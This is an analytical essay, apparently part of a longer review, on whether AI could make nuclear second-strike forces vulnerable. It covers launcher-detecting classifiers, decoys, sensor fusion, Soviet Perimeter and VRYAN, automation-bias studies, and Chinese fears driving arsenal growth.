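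Horowitz and colleagues object that the model assumes the attacker's sensors and data links work without interference. That assumption is more plausible in a surprise attack than in a nuclear crisis that grows out of a conventional war, when the defender would already be jamming sensors and hiding launchers. Their other objections, that the attacker has to track every launcher and has to do so in real time, are convincing. The objection about interference is weaker, because a conventional war can also help the attacker. For example, Israel's strikes on Iranian air defences in 2024 made it easier to fly over Iran in 2025.

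Loss raises a more basic problem with the model. It treats a launcher as found once a sensor covers the road it is on, but a person or program still has to recognize the launcher.

### What a classifier can learn

Loss and Johnson argued in 2019 that AI would identify mobile missile launchers too unreliably for a disarming strike. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures, and far more of these show trucks than launchers. If 100 vehicles in a million are launchers, a program that calls every vehicle a truck is right 99.99% of the time. Training that rewards overall accuracy can therefore teach a program to miss launchers. Adding artificial pictures of launchers to the training data makes the program miss fewer of them but mistake more trucks for launchers.

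Engineers already had partial remedies in 2019, such as penalizing a missed launcher more heavily than a false alarm. Loss and Johnson's claim that AI cannot learn rich concepts from a few examples has since become outdated. A model first trained on a huge general collection of images can often learn a new category from a handful of pictures, or even from a description. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures and could sort images into categories without any labelled examples of those categories. Its developers found it weak on satellite images, but a military can train a model on its own satellite images.

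Loss and Johnson also argued that a vehicle's form does not reveal its function. This is less of an obstacle than it was, because current models can use context, such as the support vehicles around a launcher or the base it left. Some things still can't be seen in any image, such as whether a Chinese DF-26 missile is carrying a nuclear or a conventional warhead, but this limits human analysts as much as AI.

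Some of Loss and Johnson's theoretical arguments were weak from the start. They correctly point out that no algorithm is best at every problem, but an attacker needs only one that is good at finding launchers. They also compare the task to the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 60 cities there are more possible routes than atoms in the known universe, and they take this to suggest that AI solutions often cannot scale up.

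The number of routes makes checking them one by one hopeless, but good algorithms can rule out vast numbers of routes without checking each one. By 2009 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues had proved which route through 85,900 points was the shortest. Searching images is also a different kind of task, because scanning twice as much land takes roughly twice as much computing.

Deliberate deception and the attacker's lack of a rehearsal are more lasting problems. A defender can change how its launchers look or corrupt the data that an enemy uses for training. Andrew Du and colleagues showed in 2022 that printed patches on or around a car could hide it from a program that searches aerial images. An attacker can practise on its own vehicles and follow enemy exercises, but the defender may keep its best deceptions hidden until a war. Israel had an unusual advantage because Iran had fired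 large salvoes at it twice in 2024, before the campaigns against the launchers began.

Public accounts of those campaigns reveal little about how well AI now recognizes launchers. Unnamed experts in This Is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?* say that AI-assisted analysis and better satellites and airborne sensors have greatly shortened the time between detection and strike. They give no error rates, and AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of drones, spies and control of the air.

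### False alarms and decoys

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. If there are 100 launchers among a million vehicles, a classifier that catches 99% of launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of other vehicles will find 99 launchers and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

Three weeks after Loss and Johnson's article, Kallenborn (2019) replied in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* that AI would not have to work alone. Human analysts could check its results, and spies, satellites and drones could supply training data and independent evidence of where launchers were. Human checking is quite practical at this scale. At one minute per image, 100 analysts could check all 1,099 alarms in 11 minutes, though a moving launcher would have driven about 7 km by then. But the analysts would never see the launcher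 that the classifier missed, and that launcher matters more to a disarming strike than the thousand false alarms.

Data fusion, which combines readings from different sensors, can reduce either kind of error. The table adds a second sensor that is as accurate as the first, on the assumption that their errors are independent except where decoys fool both.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Launchers found out of 100 | False alarms |
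|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 1,000 |
| Both sensors agree | 98 | 1 |
| Either sensor is enough | 99.99 | 2,000 |
| Both agree, with 200 decoys that fool only one | 98 | 1 |
| Both agree, with 200 decoys that fool both | 98 | 197 |

A painted plywood launcher that fools a camera adds almost no false alarms if radar can tell it from a real one. But a decoy with the right shape, heat and radar reflection fools both sensors, which removes most of the benefit of combining them. In 1991, tanker trucks happened to look like Scud launchers on both infrared and radar. Good hiding places also reduce the benefit, because they cause both sensors to miss the same launchers. The 99.99% in the table depends on one sensor usually catching what the other misses, but neither can see into a tunnel, so if five of the 100 launchers are underground, combining cameras and radar will not find them.

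Edward Geist, co-author of the RAND paper on AI and nuclear war, made a broader case for the defender in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. He argues that AI can help plan and coordinate deception as well as detect it, and may make war more uncertain rather than less. For example, a defender could use AI to work out which mix of decoys, false radio signals and real movements would best mislead an enemy's sensors. The defender has the advantage of knowing where its launchers are, but it may not know which sensors the enemy has or what the enemy's software looks for, so it cannot be sure that the deception works.

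### One brief opening

Kallenborn also argues that an attacker can wait for one moment when it knows where all the launchers are, rather than track them all the time. AI only has to be good enough to make such a moment possible, perhaps with some luck.

This is a serious reply, because the attacker chooses when to strike. If its sensors had every launcher in view on 1% of days, and each day were independent, it would have a 97% chance of at least one such day in a year. During a ten-day crisis the chance would be only about 10%, and few governments would start a nuclear war outside a crisis just because they could see every launcher. Kallenborn accepts that AI is unlikely to put second-strike forces at risk from day to day. He also recommends decoys and corrupted training data as defences, much the same measures that Loss and Johnson expect to defeat AI.

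The attacker would also have to know that it had found every launcher. Seeing 50 launchers does not prove that there are only 50, and Iran shows how uncertain such counts can be. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after two wars and years of close surveillance, American officials estimated with low confidence that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left. That month Iran released footage of launchers in what it called a new underground base, and Croucher could not establish whether the base was new. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, recalled that confidence in such estimates could be extremely low even with all the classified information.

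## Evidence on human error and state fears, where skeptics see greater risk

The fear that Geist and Lohn describe could also change how a state runs its own nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues (2019) expect a state that doubts its second strike to accept riskier automation. Such a state might let software judge whether an attack has begun, keep its missiles on higher alert, or authorise junior officers to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Each step makes retaliation after a real attack more certain, but also makes it easier to launch by mistake, even if the state's fear of AI-enabled counterforce is unfounded.

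Mistaken fears about an adversary's weapons predate AI. In the 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in bombers and then in missiles. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), this belief contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Perimeter, VRYAN and other cases

The Soviet Perimeter system is the best-known example of a state automating because it feared a first strike. It was designed to pass on launch authority if the high command fell silent. Depp and Scharre (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that someone has to activate the system first, and that its sensors then have to detect a nuclear attack before it starts waiting for a signal from commanders. If none came, the authority would go to a relatively junior officer on duty. Russian officials said in 2011 that Perimeter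 was ready for combat, and in 2018 that Russia had improved it.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with retired Soviet officials. The duty officer's role matters because false sensor readings could start a war on their own only if nobody had to approve the launch.

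The case of Perimeter supports the 2019 claim that fear leads to automation, but it is unclear whether the system made war more likely. Leaders who trusted it could take longer to assess a doubtful warning, because retaliation would follow even if they died waiting. Depp and Scharre weigh this benefit against the greater danger from an accident.

In the same period, the KGB had a computer program called VRYAN that estimated how close the United States was to being able to win a nuclear war. The American president's intelligence advisory board described it in a 1990 review, which the government released in 2015. The program combined tens of thousands of military, economic and political measures into a score for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. The KGB considered a score of 60 safe, and below 40 it was to tell Soviet leaders that it could not guarantee the country's security.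 By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

KGB officers abroad had orders to look for signs of a coming attack, and some reported signs that they themselves did not believe. A program like VRYAN, which relied on such reports, can make a government's existing fear look like an objective measurement. But VRYAN could not launch weapons, and how much Soviet leaders relied on it is uncertain. It is better evidence that software can reinforce fear than that fear leads a state to automate its weapons.

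The 2019 claim fits some other countries better than others. Fear can tempt leaders to automate, but they also want to keep control. North Korea, whose force is small and vulnerable, passed a law in 2022 calling for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, though the law could refer to standing orders rather than a machine. China's force was also small and vulnerable for decades, yet China stored its warheads apart from its missiles and kept launch authority in Beijing.

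It is hard to predict whether autocracies will hand nuclear decisions to machines. Horowitz suggests that rulers who distrust their own soldiers may prefer machines, because fewer people could then refuse an order to fire. AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are the least willing to hand such decisions to anyone or anything else. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, because a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects in public tenders.

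### How people respond to automated warnings

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He thought the number of missiles was suspiciously low, and early-warning radars had not detected them. The system's satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

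Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. This may exaggerate Petrov's role, since his superiors would still have had to order a launch and could have waited for radar confirmation. But an alarm is more dangerous when its recipients already expect an attack.

Suppose that a warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The table shows how likely an alarm is to seem real to officers with different expectations.

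| Officer's estimate of the chance of attack that day | How likely an alarm seems to be real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (calm) | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (serious crisis) | 50% |
| 1 in 100 (crisis, and the officer thinks the enemy can disarm the country) | 91% |

The warning system is equally accurate in all three cases. A false belief in AI-enabled counterforce could therefore make a false alarm much more convincing, even if the system contains no AI.

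Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, would add to this danger. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flight task while monitoring gauges. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right, and they knew the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, they took it about 65% of the time.

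The students had little training and nothing at stake, but professionals make similar mistakes. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although other instruments showed no fire. Later experiments found that two-person crews did no better than individuals, but that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. Nuclear officers are accountable, but they have far less experience than pilots of the event they are watching for, because every nuclear alarm so far has been a drill or a mistake. That history might make them skeptical of a machine's warning, as Petrov was, rather than too trusting.

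During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, trained soldiers operating American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so about two in eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. Depp and Scharre stress that humans were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the system they were supposed to control.

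British investigators also pointed to the Tornado's identification equipment and the battery's poor communications, so automation bias was not the only cause. A Patriot crew could fire in self-defence within about a minute, while a nuclear launch requires decisions from more people, any of whom might catch an error. But these extra checks are less useful if everyone relies on the same software.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, and some could change their answer after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

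Horowitz concludes that training and experience can reduce automation bias. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI rather than randomly assigning some of them to training. It also tested ordinary adults who risked nothing by answering wrong.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because analysts using AI had wrongly reported that it carried components for nuclear weapons. Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, adds that officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and an analyst had misidentified the cargo, so it is unclear how much the AI was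 to blame. Officials also had time to check the intelligence, which they might not have during a missile alert.

### Fast wars and nuclear-armed drones

Horowitz and colleagues also worry about how conventional automation could affect nuclear decisions. If weapons react faster than people can follow, a government may fear losing a war, or its own leaders, before it has time to think. It might then prepare to launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance. Interacting programs can also make a small problem grow quickly. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value in minutes. Nobody can halt a war for both sides the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

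AI Frontiers adds that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. The lost time matters most to a state whose retaliation depends on a few command posts or on missiles it must fire before they are hit, because a state that trusts its submarines can wait. Horowitz also points out that nuclear powers already plan for sudden conventional defeat, so faster wars would add to a danger they know about.

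A state with a weaker conventional military may be more willing to take nuclear risks. Horowitz suggests that Russia may be interested in uncrewed submarines and bombers because it sees its conventional forces as inferior to those of the United States and so relies on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. A drone that can stay at sea or in the air for months might also make retaliation more reliable for a state with few weapons.

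Depp and Scharre object that a government fires a nuclear missile only after deciding to strike, but it can send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol before deciding whether to attack. Until it decides, it has to trust the drone's software and communications. The United States lost contact with a stealth drone that ended up in Iranian hands in 2011, and in 2017 a small army drone flew more than 600 miles after its operators lost control. Losing a nuclear weapon would be far more serious. Depp and Scharre want the United States to adopt an official policy against putting nuclear weapons on recoverable drones.

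### How AI could give leaders more time

The same researchers expect some uses of AI to make nuclear war less likely. Software that detects a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to question the warning. AI could also reduce the chance of a surprise attack by detecting preparations for one, and it could replace tired or poorly trained people in tasks that machines do better. If these improvements made a state more confident that it could retaliate, it would have less reason to adopt dangerous forms of automation.

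Depp and Scharre explain that a system's design affects whether it helps. If software detects a crew fueling a missile and reports "fueling", an analyst has reason to look for more information. If it reports "preparing to launch", the report already includes a conclusion that may be wrong. They also ask whether the United States should require two independently trained AI systems to confirm a warning, much as it now requires two kinds of sensor. This would catch some errors, but both systems would have to be trained mostly on simulated attacks and might have the same gaps.

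Horowitz doubts that militaries will readily trust unreliable warning software, because they test important systems rigorously and want to control their nuclear weapons. But this caution offers less protection when a government thinks its forces are about to become vulnerable.

### Later work by the skeptics

By 2024, Depp and Scharre were asking what human control should mean in practice. American policy since 2022 has required a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. They ask whether a person who simply passes on an algorithm's recommendation to attack would satisfy that policy. A state could formally keep a human in the loop and still let an algorithm determine whether it attacks.

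In *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl and colleagues at CNAS treat the danger as depending on what role humans have, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favors attack or defence. The last factor brings back the technical dispute about hidden forces, so the report does not treat human error as a replacement for the warning about counterforce.

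Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of command networks. The Pentagon was concentrating on conventional work such as planning and intelligence analysis, and had used AI for both in Iran. Scharre and Depp welcomed China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons. That agreement does not cover mistakes like the one about the Chinese ship, because people were making the decisions throughout in that case.

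Horowitz's 2026 model predicts when such mistakes are most likely. In the first of its three stages, people trust a new technology too much, which makes automation bias most dangerous. In the second, accidents and disappointment make them trust it too little, even though it has improved. During the American Civil War, for example, Union generals kept using muzzle-loading rifles after better designs had matured. In the third stage, experience brings trust into line with what the technology can do.

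The model explains why the same AI system might be dangerous at first and useful later, but it provides no way to measure which stage a military has reached. Horowitz also accepts that some technologies never follow the pattern. Frequent software updates could keep a military from reaching the third stage, because experience with one version may not apply to the next. According to Horowitz, the danger is greatest when a military is enthusiastic enough to deploy a system before researchers have solved its safety problems.

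In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz found another possible reason to automate nuclear launches. They surveyed more than 100 British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Russia threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened, and the researchers randomly varied whether humans or an automated system controlled the launch. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It made MPs nine points more willing to back down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable.

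The result for MPs is much less certain than the result for the public. If the researchers split 100 MPs into two equal groups and opinion was close to 50–50, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about six for 1,000 members of the public. The survey also told people that the automated system existed, which a real government would have to prove. Schwartz and Horowitz recognize this difficulty and call the effects modest.

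Their finding nonetheless complicates the 2019 argument. A state confident in its second strike might still automate to make a threat more convincing, so reassuring it about its submarines would not remove the temptation to automate. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own version of Perimeter to deter an attack. Depp and Scharre reply that the United States should strengthen its ability to retaliate instead.

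### Chinese fears and the growth of China's arsenal

Chinese military writing shows that the fear the skeptics describe already exists. In November 2026 The New York Times reported on its correspondent Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the findings: Chinese military researchers worry that AI could help American forces find, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut the time American nuclear decisions take from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

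American skeptics hope that faster analysis will give a president more time to question a warning. But a Chinese planner may fear that the United States could use the same speed to attack before China can respond.

Some American experts think Chinese researchers have good reason to worry. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI, combined with phone hacking, drones and space sensors, can now track and destroy mobile targets, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to insurers using a phone app to learn how customers drive. But drivers install the app in return for a discount, while missile crews can leave their phones behind and try to mislead anyone watching.

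If Chinese leaders share their researchers' fears, a small drop in the share of warheads they expect to survive an attack could justify a large expansion of their arsenal. Suppose China wants 50 warheads to survive. It needs 500 if it expects 10% to survive, and 1,000 if fear of AI lowers that expectation to 5%. The Times, citing the Federation of American Scientists, put China's arsenal at about 620 warheads, and many forecasters expect about 1,000 by 2030. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026.

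But these developments do not show that AI caused the expansion. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and commercial satellite images revealed the new silo fields in 2021, before the recent surge in AI. China also had older reasons to worry, including American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons. A state might build silos because it no longer trusted mobile launchers to stay hidden, or because it wanted more missiles ready to launch on warning.

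Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, offers another explanation. He argues that since the 1960s, the size and shape of China's force have depended on whom its leaders considered the main adversary. China built its 1980s force with the Soviet Union in mind, but its main adversary is now the United States. AI could still play a role, because this change makes American technology more important to China's plans. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about China's motives. The timing suggests that AI more likely reinforced the expansion than started it.

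The Chinese studies are good evidence that specialists inside the military are worried, but weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Researchers may exaggerate a threat to win funding, repeat American arguments, or write partly for foreign readers. A review of studies about AI and nuclear weapons will also find people who consider the subject important. Decisions about warhead numbers and alert levels remain secret, so readers cannot tell from published articles how much weight leaders gave to AI compared with missile defence, rivalry with the United States or a desire for status.
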